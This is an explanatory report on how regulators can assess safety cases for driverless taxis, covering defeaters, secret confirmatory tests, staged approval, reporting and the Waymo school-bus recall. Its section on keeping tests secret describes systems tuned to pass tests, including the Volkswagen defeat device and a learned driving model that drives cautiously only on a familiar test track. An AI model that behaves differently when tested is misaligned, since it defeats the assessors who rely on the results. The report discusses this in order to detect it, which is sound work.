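The top claim of a safety case, such as "the taxis are acceptably safe on this city's streets", is too broad for any test to support directly. Engineers keep dividing it into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence to support or refute. The argument explains why the evidence supports each sub-claim, and why the sub-claims together support the top claim. If the applicant asserts a claim without justifying it, the claim becomes an assumption, as *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) explains. Every safety case has some assumptions, but the assessor needs to see them listed.

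The applicant's case must also state the ODD, software version and fleet size it covers. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the method to AI models, adds that a safety case must explain why the information it presents is enough.

The full safety case file may be too large for anyone outside the company to read. HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) therefore envisages sending the regulator a shorter safety case report. The shorter report is a sensible place to start, provided the assessor can trace any claim in it to the raw logs.

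### The applicant's argument about unseen situations

The EU's indicative target allows the applicant's fleet 0.27 deaths a year. Suppose the applicant reserves 0.1 of these for unseen situations and makes this claim:

> Situations of types that are missing from the approval evidence will cause no more than 0.1 deaths a year.

It offers four sub-claims:

| | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | The fleet will meet such situations about 220 times a year | 60 of the 5,000 unusual events in testing were the only ones of their type |
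| Detection | The taxis will notice at least 95% of them | In replayed recordings, the monitor flagged 57 of those 60 events |
| Fallback | After a taxi notices one, its fallback leads to a death less than once in 20,000 times | 64,000 fallbacks in testing, none of them harmful |
| Missed situations | After a taxi misses one and drives on, somebody dies no more than once in 200 times | 20 million test miles without a fatal crash |

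The applicant also states that it assumes that traffic in service will resemble traffic in the tests and that the taxis' sensors recorded every unusual event.

In the safety case, the taxis miss 5% of 220 situations a year, or 11. At one death per 200 missed situations, that is 0.055 deaths a year. The taxis notice the other 209 situations, which add about 0.01 deaths at a rate of one per 20,000. The total is just under 0.07 deaths a year, which is below 0.1.

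### Attacking the argument

There are enough harmless fallbacks to support the figure of 1 in 20,000, but nearly all of them followed false alarms, and the sub-claim is about true alarms. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, an argument that a small drone will receive its signal in the air because it receives it on the ground.

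Almost no evidence supports the figure of 1 in 200 for missed situations. The monitor missed three of the 60 events, so the applicant has records of only three such encounters, and it would need about 600 without a death to support the figure. The 20 million miles don't help, because almost all of them were ordinary driving. The company presumably chose 200 because it seemed cautious, so the figure should be listed as an assumption.

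The detection figure is better supported but too precise. The margin of error for a result of 57 out of 60 includes a true share of 86%. At that share, the taxis would miss about 31 situations a year, the predicted deaths would rise to 0.16, and the argument would fail.

The assessor should also check whether several sub-claims depend on the same assumption. Here, the estimates of frequency and detection both use only events that the taxis' own sensors recorded. Suppose roadside video shows 20 more one-off events that the sensors missed. The estimated frequency would rise to about 290 a year, and the share that the taxis notice would fall to 57 out of 80, or 71%. The taxis would miss about 84 situations a year, and the predicted deaths would be about 0.4, more than the target allows for all of the fleet's driving.

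Software may help reviewers find such overlaps. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes using language models to review safety cases. In a safety case for Baidu Apollo, DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the same operating logs supported two separate goals and might not be comprehensive enough for both. Its output didn't strictly follow the researchers' format, but an assessor could still use it as a checklist.

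Missing counter-evidence is harder to spot. The table leaves out the three track tests in which the applicant's taxis ignored a police officer and drove on when they should have stopped. The assessor can ask for every failed test of the past year and an account of what the company did about each. An applicant that reports no failures in 50,000 simulations should have to explain its results more fully than one that reports 300.

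The assessor can use these findings to decide what to request, though they don't prove that the taxis are dangerous. The applicant could stage strange scenes on a track to test the fallback, and compare its event count with recordings from other sensors. It probably can't find 600 missed situations to study. It could make such situations less deadly by lowering the taxis' speed, but it would then need to show how much that helps.

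### Recording and answering objections

In safety engineering, a defeater is a condition that would weaken or invalidate a claim. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby propose that developers search for defeaters systematically and record how they answered each one. The search is meant to counter confirmation bias, since people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it. Any defeater the developers can't resolve remains in the case as a residual doubt, which somebody has to accept openly.

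Gohar and colleagues sorted published defeaters into seven categories, including logical fallacies, changes in operating conditions and weaknesses in the evidence. An assessor can use the categories as a checklist, but the researchers found only ten suitable papers because few companies publish their safety cases.

Engineers also tend to record defeaters haphazardly, according to Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*. From 46 papers they derived 16 things a good record should contain, and arranged them under six questions. A card for the sensor problem might look like this:

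| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | The taxis' sensors may have missed unusual events, so the count of 60 may be too low |
| When? | During the authority's review of the submitted software version |
| Who? | A perception specialist at the authority |
| Why does it matter? | Two sub-claims use the count; 20 missed events would raise predicted deaths from 0.07 to 0.4 a year |
| Where? | Mainly at night and beside parked vehicles |
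| How to resolve it? | Compare the logs with 500 hours of roadside video; reopen the card if the sensors change |

The "where" entry gives the objection a definite scope, so the applicant can test it. The applicant should also keep cards for objections it rejected, with the reasons, or the next assessor will have to assess those objections from scratch. Gohar and colleagues have tried the cards on two example systems but haven't yet studied how well practitioners use them.

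A score computed from the cards can be high even when the argument fails. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 18|20 means that the developers have resolved 18 of 20 defeaters. The notation doesn't define how much confidence each resolved defeater adds. If the two open ones are the missed events and the unsupported 1 in 200, the applicant's argument fails despite a score of 90%. Probabilities aren't much better. Many practitioners doubt that anyone can put a reliable absolute probability on a whole safety case, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). An assessor who is offered "97% confidence" should ask to see the open defeaters.

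### What the standards add

Three standards help applicants and assessors notice what a safety case has left out.

Koopman led the drafting of *UL 4600*, an American standard for autonomous products that first appeared in 2020. It lists many topics and known pitfalls that a safety case should address and calls for an independent assessment, but it doesn't set a pass mark for driving.

*ISO/TS 5083* gives guidance on design, testing and work after deployment for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. Its scope, published in BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, exempts systems already in operation or under development when the document appeared, so an applicant with such a system can ignore the guidance and truthfully say it didn't apply.

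*ISO/PAS 8800* (2024) covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including how developers choose data, train a model and check it. An assessor could use it to question why the applicant thinks its training data suit the ODD, a subject that older safety standards barely address.

These documents make an applicant less likely to forget a known problem, but the applicant could work through every item in all three without thinking of a leaking water main under a street.

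### What the 2026 UN rules require

The European Commission's 2022 rules supplement tests with the manufacturer's own documentation, which the Commission considered necessary because automated driving systems are complex. The UN rules of June 2026 rely on documentation even more, requiring both a safety case and a safety management system. Auditors must examine the management system, UN News (2026) reports, and the draft called for periodic internal and external audits, according to Sidley.

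Under UN Regulation No. 185, the approval authority reviews the safety case. Under the global technical regulation, a designated assessor may do so in some countries, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Regulators will also audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to check that it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, but this audit does not cover situations that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

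According to GlobalAutoRegs, in September the UK listed requirements in Regulation 185 that had no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions that had no matching requirement. It asked whether the UN group should keep, align, simplify or remove the section on assessment. A guidance document of 13 November covers the structure of the safety case and the processes of the safety management system. Until the mismatches are resolved, an assessor would benefit from making a list that matches each requirement with a check.

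Another British paper considers approving an automated driving system as a separate unit, which a supplier could sell to several vehicle makers. This would avoid repeating the audit for every vehicle type, but it would divide the safety case between companies. The paper warns that one company might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. In the applicant's argument, for example, a supplier might vouch for detection and the taxi operator for the fallback, while nobody takes responsibility for the assumption that the sensors recorded everything.

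### What an audit of the company can show

An auditor can inspect how the company handled its last fifty unexpected problems. This is evidence of how it will probably handle problems that nobody has found yet, which the auditor can't inspect directly.

*Assessing a Safety Case*, by Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues, describes an approach developed at Waymo. Reviewers score each claim for procedural support (the company has a defined process) and implementation support (there is evidence that people follow it). They rate the state of the evidence separately. Suppose the example applicant claims that its engineers investigate every unusual event within five days. A written procedure counts as procedural support. To check implementation, the auditor picks 100 of the 5,000 events at random and finds that engineers investigated 82 on time, while most of the others waited until after a software release.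 The auditor learns that investigations run late when the company is busy, which is probably also when new problems appear.

An auditor can learn even more by following one report from the car to the design team. Before the Tempe crash, an auditor who asked what Uber's engineers had done about people crossing outside crosswalks might have discovered that the software did not account for them.

With senior management's consent, auditors could also enter, say, 20 invented but plausible reports of oddities into the company's reporting system. If only 12 reach the safety team, the company is probably losing real reports too.

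Even an excellent result is little evidence of what a taxi will do when it first encounters something new. In November 2025 Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. EVMagz reported that the programme complied with an industry best practice for assessing safety cases and with ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases. The following year Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into closed freeway lanes. The audit did not rule this out, because the auditors examined the programme and did not certify how the cars would behave at every road closure.

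The Alliance for Automotive Innovation argues against regulating safety management in detail because such rules depend on the judgement of the people involved and set no minimum for how well a vehicle performs. That is a good reason for the authority to run its own tests rather than rely on audits alone.

### Choosing tests the applicant has not seen

Authorities call their own tests confirmatory because they check the manufacturer's claims. A European Commission proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026), would let the assessor choose scenarios using the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case. The tests could be run inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. The assessor could therefore aim them at the weakest parts of the argument, such as the fallback after a true alarm.

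People outside the vehicle industry are likely to have good ideas for unfamiliar scenes. Firefighters, tram drivers and road crews could describe things they have seen on a street that engineers would be unlikely to list. Other operators' incidents are another source. The authority should compare each idea with the applicant's scenario catalogue, discard any that match, and write down a pass criterion for each of the rest before testing. For a sagging cable, it might require the taxi to stop short of the cable or pass it at walking pace.

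Suppose the authority prepares 300 such cases, publishes 100 chosen at random and keeps 200 secret. For each application it draws some of the secret ones at random. If a taxi would fail a share p of the cases, the chance that n tests include at least one failure is about 1 − (1 − p)^n. For a 95% chance, the authority needs

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

With p = 10%, this gives −3.00/−0.105 ≈ 28.4, so 29 tests are enough.

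| Share of cases the taxi would fail | Tests needed | Working days at six tests a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 3 |
| 10% | 29 | 5 |
| 5% | 59 | 10 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 |

The tests have to differ from one another. Running the same cable test 29 times shows only how reliably the taxi handles that cable.

A week of track tests can show that a taxi often mishandles unfamiliar scenes. It can't confirm a failure rate as low as 1 in 20,000, but it can provide evidence against a claimed rate. If the taxis fail in no more than 1 in 1,000 unfamiliar scenes, as the applicant claims, the chance of any failure in 29 tests is below 3%. A single failure would therefore be a strong reason to doubt the claim, unless the authority's scenes were unusually hard.

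Road tests are much less useful for this purpose. An examiner who rides in a taxi for 40 hours at an average of 30 km/h covers about 750 miles. The applicant recorded 5,000 unusual events in its latest 13.7 million test miles, or about one every 2,700 miles, so the examiner has roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing one. The ride does show whether the taxi handles ordinary traffic and obeys the law. The examiner can also note every odd moment and ask for the matching log entries afterwards. If the examiner saw a dog on the carriageway that isn't in the log, the applicant's count of unusual events is in doubt.

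### Keeping the tests secret and detecting tuning

The taxi's cameras record every test, so a case is no longer secret once it has been used. Each application uses 29 cases, so the 200 secret cases last for six applications, and the authority has to keep writing new ones. It can publish the used ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party set up a task force in September on exchanging scenario-relevant information. This might eventually help authorities share the work of writing cases, but sharing secret cases widely would make leaks more likely.

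The authority has to release some information before the test. A taxi that depends on a map needs a map of the track, so the applicant will know the layout. The authority can still hide the objects and the sequence of events until the taxi is moving, and it can rehearse the test with an ordinary car.

Repeated attempts also weaken the test. A taxi that would fail 10% of the cases has a 4.7% chance of passing 29 of them by luck. If the applicant can try ten times with fresh cases, without improving the taxi, the chance of passing at least once is 38%. The authority should count the failures from earlier attempts, or require more tests each time.

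Companies can deliberately tune a product to a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully controlled emissions only during the test. Developers can also tune a system to a test without meaning to cheat. If they know that the authority uses dummy pedestrians, they may train the taxi on dummies until it responds to their stiff legs. A learned model that has driven on one track for months might drive cautiously just because it is on that track.

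Comparing results on the published and secret cases helps reveal such tuning. Suppose the taxi passes 98 of the 100 published cases but only 23 of the 29 secret ones. The authority assigned the cases at random, so the two sets should be about equally hard. If publication had made no difference, six or more of the eight failures would fall among the secret cases only about 0.2% of the time. The assessor should then largely disregard the 98% pass rate on the published cases.

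The Alliance objects that the draft UN rules don't precisely define the scenarios for confirmatory tests, so an authority might duplicate the manufacturer's work. It suggests that an audit of the manufacturer's testing could replace the confirmatory tests. Manufacturers deserve to know how many tests there will be, what kind of criterion applies and how to appeal. But if the authority also published the scenarios, its tests would no longer include any that manufacturers hadn't seen.

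### The dispute over independence

Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations". Under American self-certification, the manufacturer alone would then decide whether its system was safe enough for public roads. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to evaluate the claims itself, require verification by independent experts, or ensure independent evaluation in some other way. NHTSA (2025) had proposed something similar in January 2025, a programme that would require independent assessments of applicants' safety processes.

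The Alliance supports safety cases but opposes reviewing them before deployment in the United States. It argues that this would amount to type approval, which NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the facilities to carry out. It also argues that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the UN text envisages. The draft also sets no deadline for decisions and no procedure for appeals, so reviews could delay vehicles that would have saved lives. The Alliance would prefer NHTSA to inspect documents and concentrate on monitoring and enforcement after deployment.

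The Alliance also wants companies to be allowed to use internal reviewers who are organisationally separate from the developers. Outside reviewers would be scarce, would see trade secrets, and might face unclear liability if they approved a system that later hurt someone. These difficulties are real, and an internal reviewer knows the system better, but that reviewer's salary depends on the company whose launch they might stop. Authorities' lack of capacity also weakens the Alliance's position, because if no authority can yet judge a safety case in depth, the manufacturer's word deserves less weight until one can.

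### How safety cases have worked elsewhere

Experience with safety cases in other industries is mixed, and there are few good comparisons. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. It also changed the regulator and many technical rules, so later accident figures can't show how much the safety cases contributed. In 2011 Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, looked for careful evaluations of the method and found mostly opinions and advice on how to write a case.

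The clearest example of a failed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, completed the case in 2005. The next year, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of 2009 found that the case had missed decades-old design flaws, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for so long. An applicant with 20 million test miles could easily make the same assumption about its driving system.

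The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but according to the review, QinetiQ supported the work without properly checking it. Hiring an outside reviewer is therefore not enough. The authority should also ask for the reviewer's defeater cards, because someone who raises no objections to a long safety case has probably not read it closely.

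## Approving in stages and monitoring after approval

Some figures in a safety case remain unsupported however carefully the authority reviews it. The example applicant assumed that at most one in 200 of the situations its taxis missed would be fatal, and no affordable track test could confirm that. A conditional approval lets the authority start with a few taxis under narrow conditions and allow more taxis, more streets and more types of weather as evidence accumulates, so it doesn't have to accept such a figure for all 1,000 taxis at once.

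Some regulators already cap the number of driverless vehicles. Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers can register at most 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year. When the European Commission lifted this cap for automated valet parking, it added a speed limit of 30 km/h and a set of test scenarios. In summer 2026 NHTSA cleared Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 taxis without steering wheels over two years while the company works to prove them safe, according to an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained that Zoox had offered promises without data to support them. A cap limits the damage if such promises turn out to be wrong, but the authority still needs a rule for when to raise it.

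### Three million miles, slowly or quickly

Suppose the authority sets a ceiling of one serious event per million miles and wants 95% confidence that the taxis are below it before the fleet grows. By the 3/n rule, the taxis must drive 3 million miles without such an event. The applicant's 20 million test miles don't count, because safety drivers may have prevented serious events. During the trial each taxi drives 200 miles a day, compared with the 137 planned for normal service.

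| | 50 cars | 500 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles a day | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Days to reach 3 million miles | 300 | 30 |

The faster route saves nine months, but it exposes about ten times as many people each day and leaves less time to react. Suppose a hidden fault causes five serious events per million miles. On average, the first event comes after 200,000 miles, which takes 50 cars 20 days and 500 cars two days. If engineers then need ten days to understand the event and stop the cars, the 50-car fleet will have an average of 0.5 more events and the 500-car fleet will have five. Thirty days also cover only one season, so a fleet that passes in July will have encountered no ice and hardly any school buses.

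The authority must also define a serious event. A ceiling of one per million miles would be far too lax if it covered only crashes with serious injuries, since human drivers have about 0.2 by Waymo's comparison. It would be fairly strict if it covered crashes with any injury, because the human figure is 3.77. The authority might count every injury crash, plus every time a taxi drives through a place where people rely on traffic to stay out, such as a closed lane with a road crew in it.

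A gate that allows no events will hold back many good systems. A fleet with an event rate at half the ceiling has only a 22% chance of driving 3 million miles without one. The authority could let the applicant continue after a single event and pass it at about 4.7 million miles if there is no second event. This raises the chance that a system exactly at the ceiling passes from 5% to nearly 8%, so a strict authority would ask for more miles. Seven events within 3 million miles would be evidence that the taxis exceed the ceiling, because a system exactly at the ceiling would have seven or more only about 3% of the time.

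Each stage should also supply evidence about the conditions it adds. If the authority wants 3 million miles in the new conditions every time, the plan might look like this:

| Taxis | Conditions added | Share of miles in those conditions | Days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Dry streets by day, up to 50 km/h | 100% | 300 |
| 200 | Night and rain | 20% | 375 |
| 500 | Roads up to 80 km/h | 30% | 100 |

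The 200 taxis would drive 3 million miles in 75 days, but four-fifths of those miles would repeat the first stage. The whole plan would take just over two years, and an applicant will probably press the authority to count all miles equally.

### Gathering evidence on people who have not agreed

Unlike the passengers in a driverless taxi, a cyclist beside it has not chosen to take part. People in a medical trial consent and can leave, and an independent board can often stop the trial early. Nobody can get consent from everyone on a street, so the authority has to decide on their behalf. It can at least give them some of the other protections that trial participants have, such as a stopping rule written before launch, published results and a clear way to claim compensation.

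Human drivers also impose risks on people who never agreed to them, and learners practise in ordinary traffic. Waiting to expand the fleet can also mean more injuries. If the applicant's taxis were as safe as Waymo's and replaced human driving, a fleet of 500 would prevent about 80 more injury crashes in 300 days than one of 50.

But the authority doesn't know at the outset whether the taxis are that good. A particular fault may also endanger different people from those who benefit from a lower crash rate. For example, a road crew gains little from fewer rear-end collisions if taxis keep driving into the lane it has closed.

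On balance, this favours a small first stage, when uncertainty is greatest, and faster growth once the company has shown that it can find and stop a fault within days. It also means that the company shouldn't use public roads to answer a question it could answer on a test track.

### What companies have to report

The UN rules of June 2026 make reporting a condition of approval. According to Consumer Reports, the draft had three tiers of reporting: prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant and critical occurrences, and periodic reports on broader trends. Vehicles must also carry a device that records safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving.

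The practical details are not yet settled. In May, the drafting group's list of future work included how to carry out the monitoring, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In October, the European Commission proposed amendments to the reporting rules. An assessor who approves a system before these details are settled should write the deadlines and reportable events into the approval.

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order has since 2021 required companies to report crashes in which the automation was active within 30 seconds of the impact. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). In May, the agency sought to renew the order's reporting requirements for three years in a streamlined form (*Agency Information Collection Activities*,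 NHTSA, 2026).

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has criticised the resulting data because companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive. Nobody can calculate a company's crash rate unless it volunteers its mileage, and only Waymo does, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). For 2021 to 2024, the institute counted 50 Cruise crashes and 10 Zoox crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Zoox's crash rate would be twice Cruise's if it had driven a tenth as far, but only a fifth of Cruise's if it had driven the same distance.

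In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage data by location. Location matters for staged approval because a national average can hide a high crash rate in a new city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but 4% above it in Austin, where Waymo had just begun operating and the sample was small.

The letter describes other problems with the records. Many crashes appear several times with conflicting details, and companies can black out whole descriptions. "Minor damage" sometimes seemed to mean a scratched bumper and sometimes a broken rear windshield. The institute discarded a quarter of the separate records it investigated, in some cases because a person was driving or no crash had occurred. It then judged 78% of the rest too minor for a human driver to report. It suggests a simpler form for minor events, which would reduce paperwork without losing early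 signs of a defect.

Better crash data would still miss dangerous driving that does not cause a crash. The UN tiers could cover such events if authorities interpret "significant" broadly enough.

### Indicators that change before anyone is hurt

Safety engineers call counts of crashes and injuries *lagging* indicators because they measure harm that has already happened. *Leading* indicators measure what tends to come before harm, such as near misses, hard braking and surprises per mile.

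Leading indicators are useful mainly because the events they count are common. Suppose the first 50 taxis brake hard once every 1,000 miles, or about 70 times a week. If a fault raises that by 50%, to 105, the increase is too large to be chance and can be detected within a week. Serious events at a rate of one per million miles would occur about once every 14 weeks, so a 50% rise in those could go unnoticed for years.

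The first stage tests the safety case's assumption about how often new types of unusual event will occur. The applicant recorded an unusual event about every 2,700 miles and expected 1.2% of future ones to be of a new type. The first stage should therefore produce about 1,100 unusual events in its 3 million miles, including about 13 of new types. If 25 are of new types, chance is unlikely to explain the excess, and the estimate of 220 encounters with new types a year for the full fleet is probably too low.

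In October the European Commission presented a test of two indicators on recordings of human drivers, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The first was the distance to the vehicle ahead, and the second was the time left before a collision if both vehicles kept their current speeds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, distance had an AUC of 0.883 and time to collision 0.832 in separating crashes from normal driving. (AUC is the same measure as the AUROC used for monitors, on which guessing scores 0.5.)

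This separation is good enough for watching trends across a fleet, but not for judging single events. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of normal driving would catch only about a quarter of the crashes. Some of the separation may also be inevitable, since the gap to the vehicle ahead always shrinks before a rear-end collision. The Commission still has to show that a fleet whose indicators worsen has more crashes later, and that the results for human drivers also hold for automated systems. It plans to extend the work to other datasets.

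A company can also improve an indicator without improving safety. For example, software that ignores more of what it detects will brake hard less often. The authority should therefore consider hard braking together with near misses, and compare both with records from outside the vehicle. Neither of the Commission's two measures would change if a taxi drove past a stopped school bus at a steady speed with an empty lane ahead.

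### How an update weakens old evidence

By July 2025 Waymo's system had driven more than 100 million miles. In August the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. With the new predictions, this feature sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

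The engineers had changed prediction, and the failure appeared in yielding. After an update, the applicant should therefore trace which functions use the output of the changed part and retest all of them:

| Change | Old evidence that still counts | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New prediction of other road users | Braking, sensor range | Every scenario in which the taxi waits, yields or sets off |
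| New camera | Braking, remote-assistance drills | Detection, alarm thresholds, the camera model in the simulator |
| Retrained end-to-end model | Vehicle hardware, braking | All driving behaviour, including the controlled-change tests |

For every update, the applicant should also replay the situations in which earlier versions failed, and the authority can add a few test cases that it keeps secret from the applicant. The applicant should then release the new version to a small part of the fleet before the rest.

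A small release alone might not have caught the school-bus fault. Waymo linked the fault to 12 traffic citations over about seven weeks, when its cars were driving roughly two million miles a week. That is one citation per 1.2 million miles, so a trial of a million miles had about a 43% chance of producing none. The fault was much more common per school bus encounter. Waymo reports thousands of these encounters a week, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). If that means 5,000, about one encounter in 3,000 led to a citation. A realistic simulation of 9,000 varied encounters would then have had a 95% chance of exposing the fault before release.

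Software updates also complicate the stage gate. If the applicant releases a new version every six weeks, 50 cars drive only 420,000 miles on each one, and the 300-day record covers about seven versions. Five hundred cars can complete the gate on a single version, which is the best technical argument for the faster route. A sensible compromise is to freeze the driving software for part of each stage, except for urgent safety fixes. The UN group has not yet decided how large a change must be before an authority has to review the system again.

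### When to restrict, recall or withdraw

A *restriction* limits where, when or in what conditions the taxis can operate, often before anyone knows the cause of a problem. In a *recall*, the manufacturer formally declares a safety defect and remedies it in every affected vehicle. It can fix software over the air while the cars stay in service. In a *withdrawal*, the authority ends its permission for the taxis to operate.

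Companies find it easier to keep operating when nobody has agreed in advance what would make them stop. The approval could therefore contain triggers like these:

| Step | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | One event that endangers children, road crews or emergency workers, or a leading indicator above its limit for a week | The taxis avoid the condition within 24 hours |
| Recall | Engineers trace an event to a fault that other taxis share | The company repairs every taxi; the restriction stays until they pass tests the developers have not seen |
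| Withdrawal | The same dangerous behaviour returns after two repairs, the company conceals an event, or seven serious events occur within 3 million miles | Driverless service ends and the company must apply again |

The first trigger will sometimes restrict a service because of a freak event, which is reasonable if the restriction is narrow and ends quickly. A restriction can also start well before a repair is ready, as when Waymo limited freeway driving while it was still developing a remedy for closed lanes.

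Triggers should be defined by what the taxi did, whatever the cause. If a trigger names a particular software fault, a company can fix that fault and declare the matter closed while its taxis keep doing the same thing for another reason.

### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, about a week after Waymo had widely deployed the August release, one of its cars slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring and later identified it as the first known case of the fault. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report, which showed a Waymo car in Atlanta on the same date that stopped for a bus, then drove around the front of it close to children who were getting off. NHTSA opened an evaluation on 17 October. The agency judged that similar incidents had likely happened before, given how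 far the fleet drove each week (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo's engineers noticed in October that cars were passing stopped school buses more often, and traced the fault. A company committee approved a fix on 30 October, and the last car received it on 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. The fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks. Under the example triggers, a restriction near school buses would have started within a day of the first event.

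The violations continued after the fix. Austin's school district, whose buses have cameras that film passing vehicles, recorded its 20th citation of the school year on 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Waymo had linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least eight of Austin's probably had another cause. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, and said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

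School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January. One was the case in which a remote assistant wrongly told a stopped car that the bus had no active signals, a mistake the update could not have prevented. Two days later, according to the NTSB, a car passed a bus on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB opened its own investigation that month.

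News reports first described Waymo working with the district to test its cars with real school buses and study their stop-arm lights in March. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that another Waymo car passed a bus that was loading children on 25 March. Tests like these would have been more useful in November, before the company declared the remedy complete.

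None of these school-bus incidents involved a collision, and human drivers committed the vast majority of the thousands of violations that Austin recorded, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so the raw counts don't show which are more likely to pass a stopped bus. The standard in the UN rules is a competent and careful driver, who wouldn't pass a stopped school bus.

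On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents that NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The behaviour therefore persisted, but the fix may still have reduced its rate, because the period after the fix was probably much longer than the period before it. To find out whether the rate fell, an outsider would need the number of incidents and the number of school bus encounters in each period. NHTSA has kept the incident totals confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

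Waymo reports no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation, as happened in the first known event. The NTSB's investigation is still open. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it may not appear until early 2028.
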